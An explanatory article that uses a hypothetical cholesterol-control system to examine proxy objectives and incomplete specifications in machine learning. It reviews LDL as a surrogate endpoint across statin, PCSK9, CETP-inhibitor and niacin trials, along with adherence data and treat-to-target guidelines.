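# Proxy objectives and incomplete specifications in deployed learned systems: the case of cholesterol control

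## What is a proxy objective, and what does the cholesterol example show?

Developers of a machine learning system choose a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make that number as high or as low as it can. Usually the number stands in for a goal, something people want that is harder to measure and may not be written down. The number is then called a proxy objective, or proxy. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of a clinical system that may be "optimized for cholesterol control, without considering the likelihood of adherence". Adherence is the extent to which a patient takes a treatment as prescribed. Such a system could recommend the strongest drug on the list to someone who will stop taking it within weeks.

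Doshi-Velez and Kim use the half-sentence to illustrate a more general argument about when people need a machine's output explained. They name no hospital, product or dataset, and they do not claim that anyone had built such a system. In their view, some systems, such as ad servers and postcode sorters, need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the result. Elsewhere, the need arises because people have formalised the problem incompletely, which they think obstructs both optimisation and evaluation. An incomplete specification is a formal statement of a task that leaves out something the goal depends on. In the cholesterol case, it leaves out whether the patient will take the pills. The resulting difference between what the proxy rewards and what the goal requires is called a mismatch.

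Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which produces quantified variance, from incompleteness, which produces some kind of unquantified bias. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location, where an engineer can calculate the likely error and account for it. Similarly, a cholesterol model trained on three hundred patients will give rough estimates, but a statistician can put an interval around them that narrows as the number of patients grows. No interval covers a consideration missing from the problem, so the model can estimate the wrong quantity very precisely. The distinction isn't fixed, because researchers can measure an omitted factor such as adherence and then quantify the bias.

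The paper classifies the cholesterol system under "mismatched objectives". The other four scenarios are scientific understanding (nobody can fully state what counts as knowledge), safety (nobody can list every way a complex system might fail), ethics (fairness may be too abstract to encode) and trade-offs between competing objectives, such as privacy and prediction quality. In the trade-off scenario, the developers have written down both objectives and lack only a way to weigh them against each other. The cholesterol case resembles this, but the system has no term for adherence, so it cannot weigh adherence against cholesterol control.

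### Cholesterol, statins and the words for a stand-in

LDL cholesterol is the cholesterol that low-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood. High levels raise the risk of heart attack and stroke, and doctors generally use statins first to lower them. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) announced the return of numerical goals for controlling LDL cholesterol: below 100 milligrams per decilitre for people at borderline or intermediate risk of a first heart attack or stroke, below 70 for those at high risk, and below 55 for people who already have diseased arteries and a very high risk of further events. A developer could take a system's objective directly from the guideline.

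Clinical trials also use proxies, called surrogate endpoints. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as something researchers measure in a trial instead of directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". A hard outcome is an event that matters in itself, such as a heart attack, disability or death. A fall in LDL cholesterol is a validated surrogate endpoint, the highest grade of surrogate. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), it has served as the basis for approving statins and other LDL-lowering drugs. This status applies only to drug approval, so it does not establish whether LDL works equally well for scoring a system that chooses between drugs for patients who may not take them.

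In machine learning, a proxy can enter through the label or the reward. A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a predictive model to predict, such as the LDL level a year after a prescription. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function from what an institution knows about a person to a decision about that person. Some policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a number, the reward, for each action or result, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the largest total reward over time.

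*Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system of this last kind. An action is a class of drug, or a combination of classes, prescribed at one visit. For heart disease, the reward is the fall between two visits in the Framingham Risk Score, a formula for cardiovascular risk based on age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, treatment for hypertension, smoking and diabetes. The algorithm maximises the sum of those falls. Heart attacks are not part of that sum, so the algorithm receives the same reward for two patients with the same readings even if one of them had a heart attack between visits.

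### From the advice to the patient's health

A cholesterol recommendation has a long way to travel before it does anyone any good:

advice → prescription → pills taken → LDL level → heart attacks and strokes → years in good health

The link at any arrow can fail. For example, clinicians may read the advice and prescribe something else. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in employment services in which researchers randomly assigned caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A tool whose users ignore it can change little, even if its suggestions are good.

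*Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance* sets out a European taxonomy that divides adherence into initiation (the patient takes a first dose), implementation (how closely the actual doses match the prescribed ones) and discontinuation (the patient stops). Persistence is the time from first dose to last. Some patients never fill the prescription or never start the treatment, and *Adherence to oral thromboprophylaxis in atrial fibrillation* notes that researchers have studied this "primary" nonadherence less than other kinds. *Medication nonadherence* quotes Hippocrates, around 400 BC, warning that patients lie about taking what they have been prescribed. Databases of prescriptions and dispensed drugs therefore show what a doctor ordered and what left the pharmacy, but not whether the patient took it.

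The same statin dose does not lower everyone's cholesterol by the same amount. In *Optimising the therapeutic response of statins using real‐world evidence and machine learning*, Krentz, Fournier and colleagues (2024) examined non-HDL cholesterol, a broader measure that includes LDL, in the British primary care records of 9,675 adults on statins. Most patients fell short of the 40% reduction that national guidance aims for, and in some the level went up. Krentz and colleagues point out that the rises are consistent with missed pills, but they also expect patients to differ in how they respond to a given dose. A clinician cannot tell from a blood test alone which of the two has happened.

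A drug can also improve a blood test without preventing heart attacks. The standard cautionary example is heart rhythm drugs. After a heart attack, frequent extra beats of the ventricles strongly predict sudden death, so suppressing them seemed sensible. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, three drugs suppressed the extra beats but markedly increased mortality. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses this case to show that a measurement can track an outcome across patients and still fail to predict a drug's effect on that outcome, because drugs do more than one thing. LDL cholesterol has a far better record than extra heartbeats, but the American College of Cardiology says researchers are still studying whether the LDL reduction from inclisiran, an injectable drug, leads to fewer cardiac events.

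Avoiding a heart attack is only part of living well. A patient who avoids one can still live with muscle pain, resent his daily regimen, or die of something else. The official definition of clinical benefit covers how people feel and function as well as how long they live.

Where developers place the proxy on this chain determines which failures affect the score. If they score a system on measured LDL, every failure upstream (the ignored advice, the unfilled prescription, the skipped pill) lowers the score, but failures downstream don't change it. If they score the system on whether prescriptions match the guideline, the skipped pill doesn't affect the score either.

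### Two readings of the example

Doshi-Velez and Kim's half-sentence leaves open how the imagined system gets its cholesterol figures, and the fault differs according to the answer.

Suppose first that the system predicts LDL as if patients took every pill. Its figures might come from trials, where patients are selected and monitored. Sarraju, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing cholesterol treatment recommendations for primary cardiovascular disease prevention*, show how far off such figures can be. In one randomised trial, a high-intensity statin lowered LDL by a median of 51%. In the records of a Northern California health system, patients on high-intensity statins had an average fall of 15.9% after a year. Sarraju and colleagues attribute the difference to adherence and to unmeasured differences in who receives which dose. The 15.9% figure is rough because it rests on only 241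 patients, but a system that predicted a 50% fall for them would still have been badly wrong.

The error can change the recommendation as well as the forecast. Let *f* be the percentage fall in LDL if a patient takes every pill, and *a* the share of pills the patient takes. As a rough approximation, assume that the real fall is *a* × *f*. Suppose a high-intensity statin has *f* = 50 for an invented patient, but it makes him feel ill, so *a* = 0.3. A moderate-intensity statin has *f* = 35 and *a* = 0.7. The system compares 50 with 35 and recommends the high-intensity statin, which lowers his LDL by 15%. The moderate one would have lowered it by 24.5%. The system fails even by its own proxy because its model of the world is wrong about how many pills he takes.

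On the other reading, the system learns from LDL as laboratories measured it in real patients. If patients miss pills, the recorded effect of their treatment is smaller, so the system takes adherence into account even though it has no adherence variable. Sarraju and colleagues built a research system of this kind from the records of 50,576 people aged 40 to 79 with no earlier cardiovascular disease or statin use. For each new patient, it finds similar past patients under four options (no statin, or one of low, moderate or high intensity), averages the change in their LDL after one year, and recommends the option with the largest average fall. Based on trial results, high-intensity statins would rank first for nearly everyone, but the system recommended them for 52% of the 8,383 patients in the test set, moderate-intensity statins for 44% and low-intensity ones for 4%.

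Krentz and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They trained a neural network to reproduce British guidelines, then refined it on patient records with a target of a 25% fall in non-HDL cholesterol, the median fall in those records. For up to 20% of patients, smaller doses than the guidelines advise were associated with greater reductions in cholesterol. They suggest the reason is that patients keep taking a dose with fewer side effects, but say their analysis cannot establish this. (Two of the authors own shares in Metadvice, the company behind the technology.) Neither study followed patients forward under the system's advice, so the apparent advantage of smaller doses may be partly due to the kind of patient who received them.

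On this reading, the objective still omits a lot. None of the 8,383 test patients in Sarraju and colleagues' study was advised to go without a statin, although their estimated five-year risk of a cardiovascular event averaged only 3%. When the score counts only the fall in LDL, a statin needs to do only slightly better than no treatment, and the burden of taking a pill for decades doesn't count against it. Side effects count only if they lead to missed pills and so to a higher LDL reading. A patient who tolerates aching legs for twelve months and quits in the fourteenth counts as a success in the data. The study also kept only patients who had a follow-up LDL measurement and stayed on a stable statin intensity, so a patient whose doctor changed the dose because of side effects would be missing from the training data. Sarraju and colleagues intended the system to inform a conversation between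 doctor and patient, in which some of this could come up, but an automated prescriber with the same objective would have no such conversation.

The original example's reference to a neglected "likelihood of adherence" fits the system that assumes patients take every pill, but the example is classified under mismatched objectives, which fits the one that learns from real blood tests and optimises them too narrowly. A test that catches one of these faults can miss the other.

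An evaluator can check whether a system wrongly assumes perfect adherence by comparing the LDL it predicts with the LDL that patients reach after the prescription. This check measures the proxy itself, and better data can correct the error. The comparison needs care because records show only what happened under the treatment a patient received, not what would have happened under another. Liu and colleagues also warn that doctors and other decision-makers act on impressions that no database contains. Randomly assigning patients to the system's advice or to usual care avoids most of this difficulty.

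A system that has learned from real blood tests could pass this comparison perfectly while its patients feel worse and stop taking the drug in the second year. Detecting this requires measuring what the objective omits: symptoms, whether patients still take the drug after three years, and how many have heart attacks. More LDL readings would only make the system better at the same incomplete task. Patients and their doctors must also decide how much muscle pain a given reduction in risk is worth.

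### Why designers use proxies at all

The choice of LDL is still understandable. Esteban, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research*, list the usual reasons for using surrogates in trials (earlier results, fewer participants and lower cost) and what researchers may give up, including reliable information about harms. Anyone who trains a model faces the same trade-off. A blood test is cheap, a clinic can repeat it every few months, and the result is already in the record. Liu and colleagues add that institutions collect most of their data for administration, and that much of it in healthcare supports insurance billing, so developers choose labels from data that others recorded for their own purposes.

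The Californian study shows why it is so tempting to use LDL as a proxy for clinical outcomes. Of its 50,576 patients, 352 took high-intensity statins. All 352 had a follow-up LDL measurement, because the study required one. At the cohort's average estimated risk of 3% over five years, they would have about eleven heart attacks, strokes or similar events between them in that time. The true figure may well be higher, since doctors tend to give stronger drugs to patients at greater risk. Even so, a developer who used these events instead of LDL would have to wait five years and then work out from a dozen or so of them which kinds of patient do best on the highest dose.

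## Does lowering cholesterol mean fewer heart attacks and a longer healthy life?

Developers who score a system on LDL assume that a treatment that lowers it will also prevent heart attacks. Researchers have tested that assumption in randomised trials for more than thirty years. The trials have strongly supported it for statins, but it failed for some other drugs. In one trial, more patients died on the drug than in the control group, even though the drug improved their cholesterol. Trial participants miss some doses, but probably fewer than ordinary patients do, so these trials come close to showing what a drug does when people take it.

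### The evidence that lower LDL prevents heart attacks

The standard estimate comes from the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools the individual records of participants in the large statin trials. Its 2010 analysis covered about 170,000 people in 26 trials. For each millimole per litre (about 39 milligrams per decilitre) by which treatment lowered LDL, the rate of major vascular events fell by 22% and deaths from any cause fell by 10%. Major vascular events are heart attacks, deaths from coronary disease, strokes, and procedures to reopen or bypass a blocked coronary artery.

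If a drug lowers LDL by *d* millimoles per litre, the expected hazard ratio (the event rate on the drug divided by the rate without it) is 0.78 to the power *d*. A fall of two millimoles per litre gives 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, or 39% fewer events. The number of events prevented depends on the patients' initial risk. A fall of one millimole per litre prevents about four events among a hundred people whose risk is 20%, and fewer than one among a hundred whose risk is 3%.

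Statins also reduce inflammation, which could explain their benefit. Trials of drugs that lower LDL in other ways help to show whether lowering LDL itself matters. Ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut. In IMPROVE-IT, a trial of 18,144 patients recently hospitalised for a heart attack or unstable angina, adding ezetimibe to a statin lowered LDL from about 70 to 54 milligrams per decilitre and cut cardiovascular events by 6%. Evolocumab is an injected antibody against PCSK9, a protein that breaks down the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL from the blood. The FOURIER trial tested it in 27,564 patients with diseased arteries, most of them already on statins. *Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Lipids and Inflammation for Secondary Prevention in Patients* reports that 9.8% of those on evolocumab had a cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% of those on placebo.

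FOURIER did not show that the drug helped patients live longer. *Focus on Baseline LDL-C and Patient Risk, Not Drug Type* attributes this to the participants' fairly low risk, their stable disease and the short follow-up, and argues that it does not count against the drug. This explanation is plausible, since the trial lasted little more than two years, but FOURIER alone could not show whether it is correct.

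*Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (Bohula, Marston and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of VESALIUS-CV, a later trial of the same drug that ran for longer, following participants for a median of 4.6 years. The trial randomly assigned 12,257 people with atherosclerosis or diabetes to evolocumab every two weeks or a placebo. None had had a heart attack or stroke, and 92% were already taking some lipid-lowering treatment. In a subgroup of about 2,000 whose blood went to a central laboratory, median LDL after 48 weeks was 45 milligrams per decilitre on evolocumab and 109 on placebo.

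Over five years, an estimated 6.2% of the evolocumab group and 8.0% of the placebo group had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) or died of coronary disease. The hazard ratio was 0.75. Adding revascularisations raised the figures to 13.4% and 16.2%. Doctors would have to treat about 56 such patients for five years to spare one of them a heart attack, ischaemic stroke or coronary death, or about 36 if revascularisations are included. Deaths from any cause were also about a fifth less frequent on evolocumab. However, this result is exploratory under the trial's rules for testing outcomes in sequence, because an earlier outcome, death from coronary disease, had shown no clear difference.

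Amgen, which makes evolocumab, paid for the trial, although an academic group analysed the data. The investigators consider the absolute benefit similar to that of statins, according to Practical Neurology's article *Adding Repatha Treatment to Lipid-Lowering Therapy Shown to Reduce Risk of First*.

### Drugs that improved the numbers and failed the patients

In the early 2000s, several companies developed drugs that inhibit CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between lipoproteins. Blocking it lowers LDL and greatly raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In population studies, people with higher HDL have a lower risk of heart disease, so the drugs looked ideal based on their effects on cholesterol.

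Pfizer tested the first CETP inhibitor, torcetrapib, in ILLUMINATE. The trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin or to atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 59 on atorvastatin alone. Major cardiovascular events were also 25% more frequent on torcetrapib. The drug had raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Most researchers attribute the harm to these side effects, which are not caused by blocking CETP, though the trial could not rule out that the drug's effect on HDL contributed.

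Evacetrapib did not raise aldosterone. In ACCELERATE, a trial of 12,092 patients with high-risk vascular disease, evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31% and more than doubled HDL, while LDL rose by 6% on placebo. Eli Lilly stopped the trial after about two years because the drug was not reducing cardiovascular events, which occurred in 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo.

Here the leading explanation lies in the measurement. An LDL test measures the cholesterol, but arteries seem to suffer according to how many particles carry it. Each particle carries one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B, so a count of that protein gives the number. Evacetrapib lowered apolipoprotein B only about half as much as it lowered LDL cholesterol. It emptied the particles more than it removed them. Two years may also have been too short. A third CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, reduced major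 coronary events by 9% over four years in REVEAL, a trial of more than 30,000 patients, and that modest benefit was about what its effect on apolipoprotein-B-carrying particles would predict. (Merck decided not to seek approval for it.)

Niacin, a B vitamin that doctors had prescribed in large doses since the 1950s, improves nearly every lipid measurement. HPS2-THRIVE compared niacin, combined with a second drug to reduce flushing, with placebo in 25,673 adults with vascular disease who were already taking statins. The niacin combination lowered average LDL by 10 milligrams per decilitre and raised HDL by 6 relative to placebo. After almost four years, 13.2% of the niacin group and 13.7% of the placebo group had had a major vascular event, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Niacin also caused new cases of diabetes, serious infections and bleeding. An earlier, smaller American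 trial, AIM-HIGH, had also found no benefit.

These failures have different implications for LDL, and the Collaboration's 22% rule helps to distinguish them. The table applies the rule to the difference in LDL between the two groups in each trial. The comparison is rough because the trials counted slightly different events and ran for different lengths of time.

| Trial | Drug | Extra fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Hazard ratio the rule predicts | Ratio observed (95% interval) |
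|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPROVE-IT | ezetimibe | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| FOURIER | evolocumab | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.92) |
| VESALIUS-CV, including revascularisation | evolocumab | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89) |
| HPS2-THRIVE | niacin | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
| ACCELERATE | evacetrapib | about 0.8 | about 0.82 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| ILLUMINATE | torcetrapib | about 0.5 | about 0.88 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |

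Niacin's results were roughly what its small effect on LDL would predict. The trial is evidence against niacin and against HDL as a target, but hardly against LDL as a target. The results for torcetrapib and evacetrapib did not match their effects on LDL. If torcetrapib's effect on LDL alone would have multiplied the risk by 0.88, its other effects must have multiplied it by about 1.4 to produce the 1.25 that the investigators saw.

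Evolocumab clearly works, but its benefit in both trials was smaller than the rule predicts. One likely reason in FOURIER is that the trial was short, since the benefit in the statin trials was smaller in the first year than in later ones. In VESALIUS-CV, some patients stopped their injections and some in the placebo group started other lipid drugs, so the gap in LDL probably narrowed after the 48-week measurement. Even so, a forecast based on the rule would probably have overstated the benefit of a powerful new drug over its first few years.

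### A CETP inhibitor reaches the market

In September 2026 the European Commission became the first regulator to approve the CETP inhibitor obicetrapib. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), says the approval drew on trials in which obicetrapib lowered LDL by up to 40% compared with placebo, and by about 50% in combination with ezetimibe. No outcome trial has yet shown whether it prevents heart attacks. *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's regulatory filing, lists the final results of such a trial, PREVAIL, among the studies required after authorisation.

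PREVAIL, NewAmsterdam Pharma's trial of obicetrapib, has enrolled over 9,500 patients who have diseased arteries and whose LDL remains too high despite treatment. The company expects interim results in early 2027. According to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, it first designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in events and then expanded it to detect 15%. It also broadened the primary endpoint to include all revascularisations instead of only urgent ones. Other recent trials do the same, and the additional events increase statistical power, but a planned procedure is a milder event than a heart attack. The interim result would be positive only if the drug also succeeded on a narrower endpoint.

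The company points to BROADWAY, one of the cholesterol trials, in which patients on obicetrapib had 21% fewer cardiovascular events over a year. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because BROADWAY was much smaller than PREVAIL and a year is a short time in which to observe heart attacks. Until PREVAIL's results are available, the case for obicetrapib depends on the belief that its effect on LDL is more like a statin's than like evacetrapib's.

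### What makes a surrogate valid?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. If LDL met this definition for heart attacks, a trial that showed whether a treatment affects LDL would also show whether it affects heart attacks.

In practice, statisticians check whether the treatment changes the surrogate, whether the surrogate predicts the outcome, and whether

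P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The equation means that once we know a patient's LDL, learning which treatment he received tells us nothing more about his chance of a heart attack. This condition, often called the Prentice criterion, is very demanding because it requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. Torcetrapib fails it, because a patient with an LDL of 60 on torcetrapib had higher blood pressure and a higher risk than a patient with the same LDL who was not taking it. Even evolocumab, a PCSK9 inhibitor, may not satisfy it exactly. Galli, Sciarretta and Crea (2025), in *VESALIUS keeps revolutionizing medicine*, note that PCSK9 inhibitors also lower lipoprotein(a), another particle linked to heart disease, by 19% to 27%, which statins and ezetimibe do not do. Some of the benefit may come from that reduction.

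The criterion is also hard to test. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but patients who have the same LDL after treatment may differ in other ways. A man on placebo with an LDL of 70 has probably had low cholesterol for most of his life. A man who reached 70 on evolocumab may have spent forty years at 150, building up plaque in his arteries. If the first man has fewer heart attacks, that is not evidence against the drug.

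For this reason many statisticians prefer to compare whole trials. They plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome and see whether the points lie near a line. The Collaboration's 22% per millimole is the slope of such a line for statins. This method keeps the benefit of randomisation, since each point compares two randomised groups, but applying the line to a new drug means assuming that the drug follows the same relationship as those already plotted.

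When that assumption fails badly, the result can be a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. This can happen when a drug harms patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as torcetrapib did. It can also happen through confounding, when a third factor improves both the surrogate and the outcome, so changing the surrogate alone does little. HDL may be an example, since people who exercise and stay slim tend to have more of it.

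The paradox can arise even when the drug acts only through the surrogate and lowering the surrogate helps on average. Suppose a drug lowers LDL by 40 points in eighty of a hundred patients, but their risk of a heart attack does not depend on LDL. In the other twenty, it raises LDL by 10 points, and each 10-point rise adds two percentage points to their risk. Average LDL falls by 30 points, and lower LDL means lower risk when averaged over all hundred patients. Yet the drug helps nobody, harms twenty and raises the average risk by 0.4 percentage points, because it lowers LDL only in the patients whose risk does not depend on it. No known LDL drug behaves this way, but one that did would look successful in a trial that recorded only LDL.

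The validity of LDL as a proxy therefore depends on the treatment and also on the population. In AURORA, a trial of 2,776 people on kidney dialysis, rosuvastatin lowered LDL by 43%, about as much as statins do in other patients, but cardiovascular events hardly changed (hazard ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). The blood test was as accurate for these patients as for anyone else, but people on dialysis often die of heart failure or sudden disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which a statin does little to prevent.

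### Healthy people over seventy

Researchers presented the results of the STAREE trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026. The trial randomly assigned 9,971 Australians aged 70 or over without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia to 40 milligrams of atorvastatin a day or a placebo. Its two primary endpoints were major cardiovascular events and disability-free survival, which means being alive without dementia or lasting physical disability.

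Atorvastatin, a statin, clearly reduced major cardiovascular events. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that 6.0% of the atorvastatin group had such an event over a median of 5.9 years, against 8.3% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.70. The drug made no clear difference to healthy survival. In the atorvastatin group, 12.8% died, developed dementia or became persistently disabled, against 13.6% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.94, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.05, so the data are compatible with both a useful benefit and a slight harm.

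The Medical Republic's *Statins deliver for the over-70s* reports that average LDL fell by 1.23 millimoles per litre on atorvastatin and by 0.42 on placebo. Under the 22% rule, the difference of 0.81 predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.82. The statin prevented more events than that, although 0.82 lies at the edge of the trial's margin of error. LDL worked well as a surrogate for cardiovascular events in this trial.

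Atorvastatin reduced heart attacks and revascularisations, but not cardiovascular deaths or dementia. Per thousand people per year, there were 2.9 heart attacks on atorvastatin and 5.0 on placebo, and 4.0 revascularisations compared with 7.0. There were 4.4 strokes compared with 5.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had 2.4 cardiovascular deaths per thousand people per year. There were 290 cases of dementia on atorvastatin and 280 on placebo. The heart attacks the drug prevented were ones that people would have survived, at least for the length of the trial.

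The American College of Cardiology's *STAREE* (2026) quotes the trial investigators' partial explanation that 80% of the deaths were from non-cardiovascular causes. Statins can do little to prevent deaths from causes such as cancer. Disability-free survival is still the right measure for a 75-year-old who takes a pill every day in the hope of staying independent, because she is at risk of all these outcomes. It is less useful for finding out how statins work, because it combines outcomes they can prevent with a larger number they cannot. A longer trial might also have found more benefit, since a heart attack at 76 can lead to heart failure at 84, which STAREE would have missed.

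People can differ on whether the goal is a longer healthy life or fewer heart attacks. Sophia Zoungas, who led the trial, said it was meant to find out whether statins help older people "live longer in good health", which makes disability-free survival the goal and preventing heart attacks a means to it. She also said that a proven way to lower the risk of heart attack and stroke would greatly reassure older people. Someone who has watched a parent recover from a heart attack has reason to want to avoid one, whether or not that adds healthy years. According to The Medical Republic's figures, doctors would have to treat 37 people for about six years to prevent one major cardiovascular event. That benefit has to be weighed against the side effects. GPnotebook's *STAREE trial* reports serious adverse events in 2.7% of each group, but more muscle, liver and diabetes-related problems among people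 taking atorvastatin.

People who already have cardiovascular disease benefit more from statins. *Rationale and design of StAtins in Frail oldEr patients with ischemic Stroke* cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which statins lowered the yearly rate of major cardiovascular events from 5.8% to 4.8% in patients aged 70 to 75 with such disease. That is one fewer event per hundred patients a year, about twice the benefit in STAREE.

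The Los Angeles Times' *Statins After 70* describes two other trials in 2026, which tested what happens when older people without heart disease *stop* taking a statin. In SAGA/SITE, which analysed 1,160 French patients aged 75 or over, 7.2% of those who stopped had died after three years, compared with 7.9% of those who continued. In STREAM, which enrolled 1,880 people aged 70 or over with at least two chronic conditions, 12.7% of those who stopped had a heart attack or ischaemic stroke, or died, within about two years, compared with 9.2% of those who continued.

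STREAM's investigators nevertheless concluded that stopping was "noninferior", meaning no worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. The average time patients lived without an event during the two years differed between the groups by 2.0 weeks, and the margin was 5.2 weeks. Two weeks sounds trivial, but it is consistent with the difference of 3.5 percentage points in events. If an extra 3.5% of patients have an event, on average about halfway through, each of them loses about a year, which averages to a little under two weeks across all patients. Vinay Prasad, in *Should a 70+year old take a statin?*, criticizes the margin as so wide that "you can parallel park a school bus" in it. He has a point, since stopping a treatment that prevented twice as many events could still have been found "noninferior". Rita Redberg, one of the trial's investigators, told HealthDay, in *AHA* (2026),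 that the small added risk rules out a general recommendation to stop, though she considers stopping safe for most people in this group.

Prasad concludes that the choice depends on preference, since some people will do anything to avoid a slightly higher risk and others would rather not take a pill even for a substantial gain. American guidance leaves room for this. For people over 75 who can expect to live at least two and a half years, it treats a moderate-intensity statin as a reasonable option once doctor and patient have talked through the likely gains and harms. A larger American trial, PREVENTABLE, is comparing atorvastatin with placebo in 20,000 people aged 75 or over, with dementia and persistent disability as its main outcomes. Prasad thinks it is a waste of public money because so few people would change their minds. But STAREE's interval includes a 16% reduction in death, dementia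 and disability, and some people who are indifferent to a milder heart attack might well take a pill for a reduction of that size.

### Should doctors treat to a number?

Even where lowering LDL helps, doctors should not necessarily aim for a particular level. American guidelines have changed twice on whether to set a target.

Until 2013, American guidelines set LDL targets, and doctors raised doses or added drugs until a patient reached the target. The 2013 guideline dropped the targets because a review had found too little trial evidence for adjusting treatment to reach them. The big statin trials had given everyone in a group the same drug at the same dose. The guideline instead recommended choosing the intensity of statin treatment according to the patient's risk. The 2018 guideline reintroduced LDL levels as thresholds. If a very-high-risk patient's LDL remained at 70 milligrams per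 decilitre or more on the strongest statin the patient could tolerate, the doctor should consider adding ezetimibe and then a PCSK9 inhibitor. Unlike a target, a threshold of this kind prompts a decision about adding a drug without committing the doctor to continue until the patient's LDL falls to a set level.

In March 2026, a new ACC/AHA guideline brought back LDL goals of below 100, 70 or 55 mg/dL, depending on risk. In the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia*, Pamela Morris, the vice-chair of the writing committee, argues that trials have shown clear benefits at LDL levels lower than earlier guidelines recommended. She and the committee's chair, Roger Blumenthal, already want a goal below 55 for everyone with diseased arteries, citing the VESALIUS-CV trial. Marc Sabatine, who chairs the group that ran the trial, told Patient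 Care Online that the results of FOURIER and VESALIUS-CV support a target of roughly 30 to 45.

The trials support these numbers less directly than this suggests. VESALIUS-CV gave every patient in the evolocumab group the same dose and did not adjust it to reach a target LDL. In the subgroup with central laboratory tests, a quarter of patients on the drug still had an LDL above 73 after 48 weeks, and their outcomes are included in the 25% reduction. The trial shows that adding evolocumab helps patients like these, but not that a patient who has reached 65 on a statin would gain from a further drug to get him below 55. Advocates also cite FOURIER, in which the patients who reached the lowest LDL had the fewest events. Those patients were not randomly assigned to reach a low level, and they may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their starting LDL.

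Cholesterol goals have practical arguments in their favour. A number gives doctor and patient something to check, and a disappointing result prompts them to ask whether the patient missed doses or responded weakly to the drug. A goal also allows a smaller dose for someone who responds well.

LODESTAR, a South Korean trial published in 2023, assigned 4,400 patients with coronary artery disease to one of two approaches. In one group, doctors adjusted the statin to bring LDL to between 50 and 70. In the other, every patient received a high-intensity statin. After three years, 8.1% of the first group and 8.7% of the second had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a revascularisation. Treating to a target met the trial's test for being no worse, but the test allowed a difference of three percentage points, which is generous when fewer than 9% of patients had any of these events. Fewer patients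 in the target group needed high-intensity statins, and the combined rate of new diabetes and a few other unwanted effects was lower.

LODESTAR supports both approaches, because treating to a target worked as well as giving a fixed dose and used less drug. It cannot show whether a lower LDL is better, because the two groups ended up with almost the same average level, 69 and 68. Treat Stroke to Target, a French and Korean trial, did compare levels. It randomly assigned 2,860 people who had had a stroke or a warning stroke to an LDL target below 70 or one between 90 and 110. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 8.5% of the lower-target group and 10.9% of the other. The trial ended early for lack of money, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it is direct evidence that aiming lower can help. It did not test still lower targets, such as 55 or 30.

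Nearly all the patients in these two trials reached their levels on statins, with ezetimibe added for some. The 2026 guideline recommends particular drugs to add when a statin is not enough, but a system scored only on whether patients reach the goal would score no better for choosing them over any other drug that lowers LDL as far. In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib lowered average LDL from about 80 to about 60, below the goal of 70 for patients at high risk.

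## What happens when patients do not take what the system recommends?

Ordinary patients tend to miss more pills than trial participants do, and their cholesterol falls less as a result. In *Understanding the causes and consequences of low statin adherence*, Türkmen, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, whose general practitioners had prescribed atorvastatin or simvastatin. They calculated the proportion of days covered for each patient by dividing the number of tablets prescribed in the first year by the number of days. It was above 95% for 59% of patients, between 50% and 95% for 33%, and below 50% for 8%. LDL cholesterol fell by up to 38% in patients with more than 95% of days covered, and by 15% in those with less than 50%.

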